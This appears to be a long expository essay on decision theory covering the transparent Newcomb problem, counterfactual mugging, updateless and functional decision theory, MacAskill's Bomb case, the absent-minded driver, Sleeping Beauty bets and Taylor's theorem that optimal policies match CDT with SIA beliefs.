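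With transparent boxes, the input includes the sight of the money. An agent that trusts its eyes gives a full box a probability of 1 whichever act it is considering:

V(one-box | full box) = $1,000,000

V(two-box | full box) = $1,001,000

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an EDT agent that sees a full large box takes both boxes. Its copy did the same when the Predictor showed it a full box, so the real agent finds the large box empty. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent that believes the report of tails refuses to pay. Its copy refuses too, so the agent gets nothing when the coin lands heads. The reference entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* lists both CDT and EDT among the theories that refuse.

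EDT fails here even though the choice is linked to the forecast as tightly as it was with the opaque box. It fails because the agent's input has already settled the question that its choice would have been evidence about. Paying is good news only if the coin landed heads, and an agent that believes the report of tails gives heads a probability of zero.

If the Predictor is perfect, a trusting agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million never sees a real million, because the Predictor never gives it one. Only its copy sees a full box, so whenever the agent believes the million is there, it is wrong. Arbital avoids this by requiring that the Predictor could conceivably get the next case wrong. Without that requirement, an agent that sees a full box and considers taking both would have to condition on something it can tell is impossible, which leaves the probabilities in EDT's formula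 undefined.

A variant that Drescher wrote out as a short computer program avoids the impossibility without making the Predictor fallible. The program calls the agent's decision function with "box contains $1M" as its input. It also checks whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The million goes into the box if exactly one of two things is true: the function returned one-boxing, or the digit is zero. For an agent that can't compute the digit, the chance of a zero is 1/10, so even a committed two-boxer will sometimes find a real million. If the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, its expected payoff before it sees anything is

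One-box on seeing the million: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100

Two-box on seeing the million: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent that sees the million still calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and this leaves it almost $800,000 poorer on average.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* responds to an argument by the writer's friends that an EDT agent would protect itself by committing in advance. The essay tests this idea by letting the agent put $1,001 in escrow, which it gets back only if it one-boxes. Taking both boxes would then net $999,999, a dollar less than taking one. But the essay's attempt to get EDT to make this commitment ran into difficulties. Even if they can be overcome, the agent has to understand the whole arrangement and have a chance to commit before it sees the boxes, and Nesov's agent has no such chance.

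Some philosophers don't regard two-boxing here as a failure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers it insane to leave $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and the million is in plain view. The comparison with business-class passengers is more persuasive here than it was for the opaque box, because this agent can see whether the million is there. Schwarz's position is reasonable for an agent that is seeing the real boxes, but the Predictor shows the same full box to the copy, for whom there is no million.

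### An honest Predictor that lies

Nesov stipulates that the Predictor is absolutely honest, with "no word-twisting", so that the agent can't escape the problem by disputing the report that the coin landed tails. That honesty is hard to reconcile with the false report to the copy. Stuart Armstrong noticed this in late 2012 in *Omega lies*, the sequel to a post of 23 October on counterfactual mugging.

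Armstrong thought a Predictor that runs no simulation was only slightly better off. It doesn't lie to anyone, but it has to estimate how the agent would react to false information from a source the agent had every reason to trust. One commenter made a similar point about decision theories. To find out what a theory recommends after a report of tails, the Predictor has to trace the theory's reasoning from that report, even if the report is false. This doesn't settle whether anything conscious hears the false report.

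One critic called the point verbal nitpicking, arguing that nobody lies by estimating what would happen in a hypothetical situation. Another promised to pay Armstrong £10 each time it proved useful to have kept the point in mind.

A more substantial reply was that the Predictor's record could replace its assurances. If everyone knows how often it is right about one-boxers and how often it is right about two-boxers, nobody has to lie. As these rates approach 100%, the problem seems to approach the original one, which would make the lie irrelevant. This works for the opaque box, where the statement to the copy didn't affect the payoffs anyway. It doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, because the Predictor's accuracy there still concerns how the agent would respond to a report of tails when the coin has landed heads.

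The most discussed repair was a truthful announcement that this is either a simulation or reality. One commenter extended the worry about copies that care about their own winnings into an argument for taking both boxes when one is opaque. If an agent sometimes takes one box and sometimes two, the Predictor might need to simulate it many times to measure its tendencies, so the agent should think it is probably in a simulation. Inside a simulation the Predictor hasn't decided anything yet, so a copy that wants simulated money should take both boxes. Others replied that the Predictor needs to simulate a deterministic agent only once, and that one can stipulate that copies are paid nothing.

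A copy might care about survival as well as money. Another reader thought that anyone who heard the announcement would see at least a 50% chance of being switched off after answering, and would try to keep the answer from the Predictor for as long as possible. A million dollars would not make up for ceasing to exist. The problem could also stipulate that the copy is indifferent to its own survival, but each added stipulation makes the problem less like one that an ordinary person could face.

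A third difficulty is deciding what counts as a copy. To use the announcement, a CDT agent has to identify the processes that might be itself, and nobody in the discussion knew how to design an agent that could do this. It was unclear whether an imprecise simulation, an encrypted one, or a prediction made without any simulation would count. A defender of updateless choice, the policy of acting on probabilities held before the input arrived, suggested looking for correlations between the agent's choice and other events instead of for copies. Skeptics answered that nobody knew how to compute those correlations either. The defender replied that every agent needs some way to reason about unproven mathematical facts, if only to decide whether a hard problem is worth working on, so this approach at least adds no new requirement.

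A corresponding announcement for counterfactual mugging would be that either the coin landed tails, or it landed heads and the Predictor is running a simulation to see whether the agent would pay. This would be true for both the copy and the real agent. An agent that believed the announcement would still consider heads possible, and paying might then earn $10,000. The repair works by adding this doubt to the input. In Nesov's version, the agent is told only that the coin landed tails, so it has to find some other way to allow for the possibility of heads.

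One way is to stop updating on the input. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* describes an agent that doesn't condition on its observations and chooses the action with the highest unconditional expected utility. An earlier version of much the same idea, which *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* came to reject, had the agent forget that it had seen a full box. A commenter on *Omega lies* defended not updating by arguing that an agent looking at a full box doesn't yet know which possible world it is seeing, so it can't use what it sees to rule any out.

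The other way is for the agent to keep updating on what it hears, without assuming that the report is true. Armstrong had suggested this in the post that *Omega lies* continues. Hearing "tails" doesn't establish that the coin landed tails, because the listener may be the copy under test. An agent that reasons like this learns from the report that the Predictor has said "tails", and then has to work out how likely the Predictor is to say so when the coin has landed heads.

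## Choosing a policy without updating on the input, 2009 to 2019

Nesov posted his problem on 19 March 2009, and the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai described an algorithm that does not update on its input, meaning that it chooses its output without first ruling out the worlds that conflict with that input. The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later.

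### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. If S, given X, returned Y instead of some other output Z, every program that runs S on X would get Y, and so would every program that runs a different subroutine with the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind. A Predictor's simulation of the agent is then another place where the world runs S on X, and the agent chooses for all such places at once without having to work out which of them it is in.

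An agent that is unsure which program its world is keeps a list of candidates and has preferences about how each of them runs. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the expected utility of returning Y on input X is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E runs over the possible combined histories of all the programs, U(E) is the value of E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on receiving X. The agent returns the Y that scores highest. M stands for "mathematical intuition". Dai had no method for calculating it and listed it as an open problem, since tracing the effects of an agent's output through a complicated program can depend on mathematical facts the agent hasn't worked out.

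In this formula, the input X only identifies which response the agent is choosing. An agent that updates would also lower the probability of worlds where the input is false, but here those worlds keep their original weight in the sum. The agent can ignore one of them only if nothing there depends on its response to X, because that world then adds the same amount to every option.

An agent that never updates can still act as if it had learned from what it sees. *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that appears. The best policy over all possible draw orders is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. The agent therefore starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after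 one red ball, just as an updating agent would.

The two kinds of agent agree there because the score for each prediction depends only on the response to the draws that really happened. Suppose that in every world the input is fixed and the payoff depends only on the response to that input. The expected payoff of a policy π then splits into separate sums, one for each input o:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · [Σ P(w | o) · u(w, π(o))]

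An updating agent that receives o maximizes the part in brackets, so the best policy does too. In a spoofed-input problem the sum doesn't split this way, because the payoff in one world depends on the response to an input that belongs to another world.

### From one response to a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai published a corrected version of the theory, UDT1.1, and the original is now called UDT1. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, illustrates the fault in UDT1 with a coin toss. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

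A UDT1 agent that sees heads chooses only its response to heads. Suppose it thinks it would choose $20 after tails with probability r, whatever it does now. Choosing $20 is then worth 20r and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it chooses $10 whenever r is below 1/3. An agent that starts out thinking it is unlikely to choose $20 can therefore end up choosing $10 whether it sees heads or tails, even though choosing $20 in both cases would earn it twice as much.

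UDT1.1 compares whole policies. As McAllister sets it out, the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs that it might, for all it knows, be carrying out, and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent first finds the best mapping, f*, then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). In the coin example, choosing $20 after both results is worth $20, choosing $10 after both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. The agent could do this whole calculation before the coin is tossed, because it uses its input only to look up its choice in f*.

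A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already suggested something close to this. The algorithm would assume that its creator had unlimited time to write a table listing the best output for every possible input, then look up the entry for its input, X. Another commenter proposed calling it "pass the buck" decision theory.

### The best policies in the two problems

UDT1.1 recommends the ex ante optimal policy. In the transparent-box problem under Drescher's rule, the Predictor fills the large box if a copy that sees it full takes only that box. With a perfect Predictor, the four policies have these results:

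| On seeing a full box, take | On seeing an empty box, take | The large box is | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large box | Only the large box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Only the large box | Both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Only the large box | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

The response to an empty box matters only for agents that would take both boxes on seeing a full one, because the others never find the box empty. UDT1 also gets this problem right. On seeing a full box, it compares $1,000,000 with at most $1,000, so its choice doesn't depend on how it would respond to an empty one.

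In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes a choice on only one input, the request for money. Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. UDT recommends paying because that policy is worth $4,950 more on average.

The Predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for paying to be the better choice. If it forecasts either response correctly with probability p, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better when p is above 50.5%.

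CDT and EDT agents may also favor paying, but only if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's entry, a CDT agent would commit to paying before the Predictor scans it, since the commitment would then affect the simulation. After the scan it refuses, even if nobody has seen the coin yet. An EDT agent would still agree at that point and refuses only once it learns the result. A UDT agent acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them in advance. According to the same entry, CDT and EDT agents may also pay if they assign some probability to being the simulation. A theorem later linked this reasoning to the best policy.

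### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a relative of UDT that looks more like CDT. A functional decision theory (FDT) agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say the calculators "subjunctively depend" on the same function. An agent and an accurate prediction of it are linked in the same way.

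For an agent with beliefs P, a graph G that shows what depends on what, and an input x, the rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the payoff. The "do" operator sets the function's output to a, changes everything that depends on that output and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent applies the same operation to its physical act and also conditions on x. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which output to set, much as in UDT1. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

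Their transparent-box Predictor is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that the agent takes both boxes if it finds the large one empty. For an agent looking at a full box, the two outputs are worth

One-box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = $990,000 + $10q

Two-box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = $10,010 + $990q

Even when q is 1, the expected payoff is $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Although the agent can see the million, it evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a world in which the box would probably have been empty. The paper doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but its rule recommends paying there too, because the agent still counts the heads outcome after being told the coin landed tails.

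Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. An agent with a policy of paying loses $1,000 every time. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

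They argue in part that information shouldn't hurt an agent. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing transparent boxes, because wearing it would restore the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which the agent gets rich. They find it alarming that someone following a theory of rational choice would pay not to see what is in front of them. They also argue that if it's rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it's rational to perform the act without the binding. Anyone who thinks binding is useful precisely because it removes a later choice will reject this step, as Drescher did when he argued that wanting to be someone who pays isn't yet a reason to pay.

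### Parfit's hitchhiker and impossible inputs

Many people who would take both transparent boxes have the opposite reaction to a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town if you agree to pay $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she is very good at detecting lies. Once you are in town, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so a driver who can tell that you reason this way leaves you to die.

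Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent-box problem in another setting. The driver provides something worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that you will give up $1,000 once you find yourself in town. They suspect people judge the cases differently because death in the desert is vivid in one and a pile of money in the other, or because refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life. The moral explanation seems strong enough to make the hitchhiker case a poor guide to the transparent-box problem, because most people think you should pay a rescuer even if she can't predict anything.

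In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), Chris Leong pointed out a logical difficulty in the story. A driver who predicts perfectly never picks up someone who never pays, so such a person is never in town. Asking what they would do in town therefore assumes a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Yet the driver seems to need an answer before she can leave them behind.

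The question makes sense again if the driver can make mistakes. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and picks up anyone when it is 1. Then a person who never pays sometimes reaches town. Leong objects that an agent might reasonably want to act one way with a perfect driver and another way with a nearly perfect one. Saying that the driver checks whether it would be consistent for the person to be in town doesn't help either, because it is unclear what it could mean to commit to refusing in a situation that can't arise.

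Leong's solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations. A decision algorithm can receive the message "you are in town" and return an output, even though it would be contradictory for this person to be in town. In his model, a procedure turns the agent's observations into a label for a state of the world, and the decision algorithm maps labels to acts. The label for "in town" exists even for an agent who can never get there. The driver feeds that label to the algorithm and gets "don't pay", so she drives on.

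Leong later added that UDT already works in much the same way. Each mapping that UDT1.1 compares has an entry for every input, including inputs that the agent could never receive if it followed that mapping. Seeing the transparent box full is such an input for anyone who would take both boxes. In practice, the Predictor can read that entry by spoofing the input.

FDT still has a different contradiction. If the function returns "pay" on some input, returning "refuse" on that input is mathematically impossible, yet an FDT agent has to suppose that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory theory of such suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from claims that may turn out to be impossible.

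Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, isn't reassured. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he notes that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty and would also contain a million. Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. Such agents are possible, so the agent wouldn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. This is close to comparing policies and seems to preserve most of what FDT recommends.

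### Training a character to ignore what it sees

One can easily check how a computer program would respond to an input it never received. Alexander and Pedersen (2022) use this in *Pseudo-visibility* to design a video game mechanic. A player who drinks a certain potion becomes "pseudo-visible". Other characters can still see the player, but their training has given them a reason to act as if they couldn't.

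The designers train each character by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its policy according to the rewards it earns. At every step the training environment draws the scene without the player and then adds the player on top. The character acts on the complete picture, O. If the player is pseudo-visible, the environment also queries the character's policy on the picture without the player, O′. When the two acts differ, it subtracts a penalty q:

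reward = R − q if π(O) ≠ π(O′), and R otherwise

R is the reward the character would ordinarily get. This is a spoofed-input problem by the test for the two kinds, because the reward depends on how the policy responds to an empty scene that the character isn't looking at.

A guard weighs the penalty against other losses, so it may ignore a pseudo-visible thief until the thief gets close to the treasure, then accept the penalty because losing the treasure would be worse. Alexander and Pedersen also imagine soldiers who learn to cooperate. One points at the player and takes the penalty, and the rest open fire without penalty because they would have responded to the pointing even if the player had been erased from the picture.

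In another of their examples, a street racer swerves all over the road whether or not anyone is nearby. It can then cut off a pseudo-visible player without losing anything, since it would have swerved anyway. Changing its response to an empty road benefits the racer by leaving it free to act on a full one. An agent that adjusted one response at a time could miss this, for the same reason that UDT1 can end up with $10.

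Alexander and Pedersen suspected that the learning agents of the time would have trouble discovering the rule, since those agents didn't consider what they would have done on seeing something else. They proposed a wrapper that adds to each picture the action the agent would take if the player were erased from it. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment. They also warn that the extra query must not change the agent. For example, if the policy draws on a shared random-number generator, the extra query can alter the answer and make the comparison invalid.

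### Schwarz's criticism

A pseudo-visible thief may get away with the treasure if the guard ignores it for too long. Updateless agents also accept losses they can foresee, which is the main objection to them. Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. He thinks this person should obviously pay. FDT may recommend refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. But this person is already being blackmailed, and Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

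One of Schwarz's readers objected that FDT does pay small demands if the blackmailer is fallible. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing a $1 demand is the better policy only when the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers less than once in a million times. That is extraordinary accuracy, so the reader has a point, but Schwarz needs only one possible case, and the objection doesn't rule it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that their agents end up richer. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that among people already looking at a full transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents come out ahead only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see a full box. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational once the agent is in front of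 the boxes. Both sides agree about the sums of money but disagree about whether to judge the choice by its results in the agent's situation or by the results of being disposed to make it.

Schwarz tidied up a reader's example that avoids the distraction of a million dollars. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9, and was so amused that she paid him the full $20. Otherwise she would have paid him $10. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares the $11 it would have after returning the money with the $10 it would have been paid otherwise, and returns the $9 even though it already has the $20. The example has the same structure as the problem with the box of money, but the loss is easier to feel.

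Schwarz also objects that FDT agents consider more than their own dispositions. Suppose having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather exist, so FDT tells you to have children and be miserable. A reader replied that the father's choice can't have been the same, because his existence didn't depend on it the way yours does. Schwarz answered that you only need reason to believe it was the same. But the example then works only for someone who hasn't thought through why the father chose as he did.

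Schwarz himself proposes changing what agents want. A CDT agent with enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay blackmailers, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. He concedes that such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but thinks that problem rarely comes up. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead keeps the updateless recommendations but explains them as cooperation with one's past self, which isn't strictly a matter of decision theory. Paying in counterfactual mugging then resembles keeping a promise, although Nesov's agent never made one.

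### Bomb

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill published a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A Predictor, now long dead, simulated you. It put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing there if the simulation took Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

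FDT recommends taking Left because, if your decision function returned Left, the simulation would almost certainly have returned Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, because you can see the bomb. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option that gives you the most if you are certain what each option will give you.

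Defenders reply that taking Left is the better policy. If avoiding that death is worth L dollars to you, a policy of taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × L dollars on average, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is cheaper unless L is more than 10²⁶. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving across town to a cheaper shop. MacAskill can accept all of this, because his principle applies to someone who already knows that the rare mistake has happened.

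The calculation also depends on what the simulation saw, which MacAskill's description doesn't specify. If the Predictor showed it an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the real Left box is almost always empty. In the one case in a trillion trillion when it isn't, you take Right, pay $100 and live. An updateless agent needs to take the box with the bomb only if the Predictor also showed the simulation a bomb, before deciding whether to plant a real one.

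In that version the input is spoofed, so defenders have a second reply, which is that Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply because you can't be certain the bomb you see is real. If you would take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time, while the real person sees one only once in a trillion trillion times. Whoever sees the bomb is therefore almost certainly the simulation. The simulation can take Left safely, provided the Predictor switches the simulation off before the explosion, and its choice saves the real person $100.

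A forum user called dxu had made a similar point about blackmail, which one of Schwarz's readers quoted to him. On dxu's account, the person receiving the demand might be real or might be a hypothetical version whom the blackmailer is considering, and the decision to pay or refuse settles which. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. That is a good answer if the blackmailer only reasons about him, but it is much weaker against a Predictor that runs a detailed simulation, because the simulated Schwarz would be just as sure.

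The second reply also has a weakness, because an agent that updates while allowing that it may be the copy can settle on either box, depending on what it already expects itself to do. If you would take Right, the simulation and the real person both see a bomb, so your chance of being the real person is about one half. Saving someone $100 isn't worth a 50% risk of burning to death, so you have good reason to keep taking Right. An agent that instead compares the two policies from the start takes Left.

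## Doubting the input, and the theorem that links it to policy choice, 1997 to 2019

An agent can doubt its input and still update on it. When it hears "the coin landed tails", it rules out only the positions where nobody hears those words. It could still be a copy that hears them after the coin landed heads.

To act on this doubt, the agent needs a probability for each position it might occupy and an assumption about what it does at the other positions. Economists studied both questions using a story about a forgetful driver, which has no Predictor or false input.

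### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his midnight drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

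If he can't randomize, his best plan is to drive straight on and settle for the motel. But when he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection.

The conflict remains if he can randomize. Suppose he continues with probability c at each intersection. His expected payoff is

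4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

which is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. With this plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so at an intersection he should believe he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs "consistent" because they match the share of visits he would make to each intersection over many trips. This is SIA's rule.

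The driver now reviews his plan, assuming that he will use whatever c he picks at both intersections. Given his 3/5 belief, the best c appears to be 1/3. The only plan he would not revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 on average instead of 1.33. His reasoning seems to count his choice at the second intersection twice, once as a consequence of the plan he adopts at the first and again because he might already be at the second.

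Piccione and Rubinstein's repair treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self, who takes the other self's behavior as given. If the other self exits with probability 1/3, then

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. A self that holds the other selves' choices fixed and considers what its own act will cause is following CDT, so their result already combines CDT with SIA, although they use neither name.

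They weren't sure this was the right way to reason. They thought it was obviously correct for the driver to commit to the best plan while still at the bar, but found some appeal in both ways of thinking once he was on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the separate-selves approach to games with several players and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

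Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a halfer's rule, which keeps each complete trip's prior probability and divides it equally among the intersections visited on that trip. Under this rule, a driver following the best plan assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for exiting, so the best plan fails the test.

They found a second problem with the halfer's rule. Suppose an agent faces a decision once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, as Sleeping Beauty does. Each time, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. The halfer accepts every time, so it has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

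### Which beliefs go with which theory

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed how to make this kind of loss certain with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed heads. A halfer thinks all these prices are fair. After heads she wakes once, spending 25 in total and collecting 20, and after tails she wakes twice, spending 35 and collecting 30, so she loses 5 either way.

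A halfer who follows EDT avoids the loss by refusing to buy a ticket. She takes buying one now as evidence that she buys one at every waking, so she would lose 20 on two tickets after tails and gain 10 on one after heads. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed this out in 2008, using an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a thesis whose chapter on Sleeping Beauty appeared as an article in 2010, makes the connection general. Let N(w) be the number of wakings in world w, and X(w) the net payoff there from accepting a bet once. A halfer who follows EDT uses the prior probability P(w) but multiplies the payoff by N(w), because she expects to bet at every waking. A thirder who follows CDT counts the payoff once but has already multiplied the probability by N(w). Both accept the bet exactly when

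Σ P(w) · N(w) · X(w) > 0

A halfer who follows CDT leaves out the factor N(w), and a thirder who follows EDT applies it twice. Briggs proves that agents who bet by the formula above are immune to Dutch books, and concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

It is odd that what Beauty should believe about a coin depends on how she ought to make decisions. Briggs also gives a reason to prefer thirding that doesn't involve bets, which is that irrelevant details can change a halfer's beliefs. On the usual reading of halfing, if Beauty sees red paper at one waking and blue paper at the other, in random order, seeing either color lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. But halfers can use the link between beliefs and decision theories to argue against CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defense of halfing,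 responds to Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. The transparent-box problem doesn't meet this condition, because the agent may see a full box or an empty one.

### Taylor's theorem

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a version of the result that allows many inputs. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes a decision problem as a process that moves from state to state until it reaches a final one. An observation function m gives the input m(s) that the agent receives in state s. The agent remembers no earlier inputs, so its policy π sets the probability of each act from the current input alone. The next state depends on the current state and the act. Only final states have utilities, and the expected number of steps must be finite.

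Several states can share one input, and the input doesn't have to be true in all of them. For example, the input "full box" can occur both in a state where the real agent sees a real million and in a state where the copy sees a simulated million. Taylor says both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit this description if the Predictor runs a copy. Cases where the Predictor runs no copy need a separate argument.

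The theorem uses two quantities. The visit frequency F(s) is the expected number of times the process enters state s when the agent follows π. The value Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking act a in state s once and following π at every other point. On receiving input o, a CDT agent with SIA beliefs scores each act by

Σ F(s) · Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over the states whose input is o. The frequencies are SIA's weights. Dividing them by their total would turn them into probabilities, but this wouldn't change which act comes out on top. A policy endorses itself if, on every input, each act it might take has the highest score.

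Taylor proves that every ex ante optimal policy endorses itself. The proof goes like this:

1. Take a policy that sometimes chooses act b on input o. Shift a small probability ε from b to another act a, on that input only.
2. Each time the process enters a state s with input o, the agent now takes a instead of b with probability ε. A single switch changes the expected payoff by Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).
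3. The agent may switch more than once in the same run, but the probability of this is proportional to ε² and becomes negligible as ε shrinks. The effects of separate visits therefore simply add up.
4. For small ε, the ex ante payoff changes by ε · Σ F(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].
5. If a has a higher score than b, this change is positive. The original policy was then not optimal.

So the optimal policy never takes an act that CDT with SIA would reject. The calculation also shows why SIA is the right assumption to combine with CDT here. If a small policy change affects one state twice as often as another, its effect on that state matters twice as much to the average payoff, and SIA gives that state twice the weight.

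The agent has to be able to randomize, because step 1 makes a policy slightly more likely to choose a. For example, if the driver can't toss a coin, his best plan is to drive straight on, but if he follows it, he will judge at an intersection that turning off is better.

### The transparent boxes

Under Drescher's rule for the transparent boxes, the Predictor makes its forecast by showing a copy a full box. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box, and suppose it takes both when the large box is empty. The Predictor fills the real box with probability p, so the expected payoff is

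p × [1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000p − 1,000p²

The copy always sees a full box, and the real agent sees one with probability p. So by SIA, an agent who sees a full box is the copy with probability 1/(1 + p). This probability is 1/2 for a committed one-boxer and 1 for a committed two-boxer.

The next step is to find what one-boxing gains at each position. If the copy takes one box, the real agent gets $1,000,000, plus $1,000 with probability 1 − p. If the copy takes both boxes, the real agent gets $1,000.

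| Who sees the full box | Expected visits | Gain from taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | 1 | 1,000,000 − 1,000p |
| The real agent | p | −1,000 |

Multiplying each gain by its expected number of visits and adding the results gives

1 × (1,000,000 − 1,000p) + p × (−1,000) = 1,000,000 − 2,000p

This equals the slope of the expected payoff, as the theorem requires. It is positive for every p from 0 to 1, so one-boxing is the only policy that an agent following it would also judge best. Dividing by 1 + p gives the advantage of one-boxing that the agent would calculate, which is $499,000 for a committed one-boxer and $1,000,000 for a committed two-boxer.

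This CDT agent updates on what it sees, and it leaves the $1,000 behind for the same causal reason as Aaronson's chooser. In both cases, the copy has to care about the real agent's money. Taylor's setup ensures this by assigning utility only to how the whole process ends.

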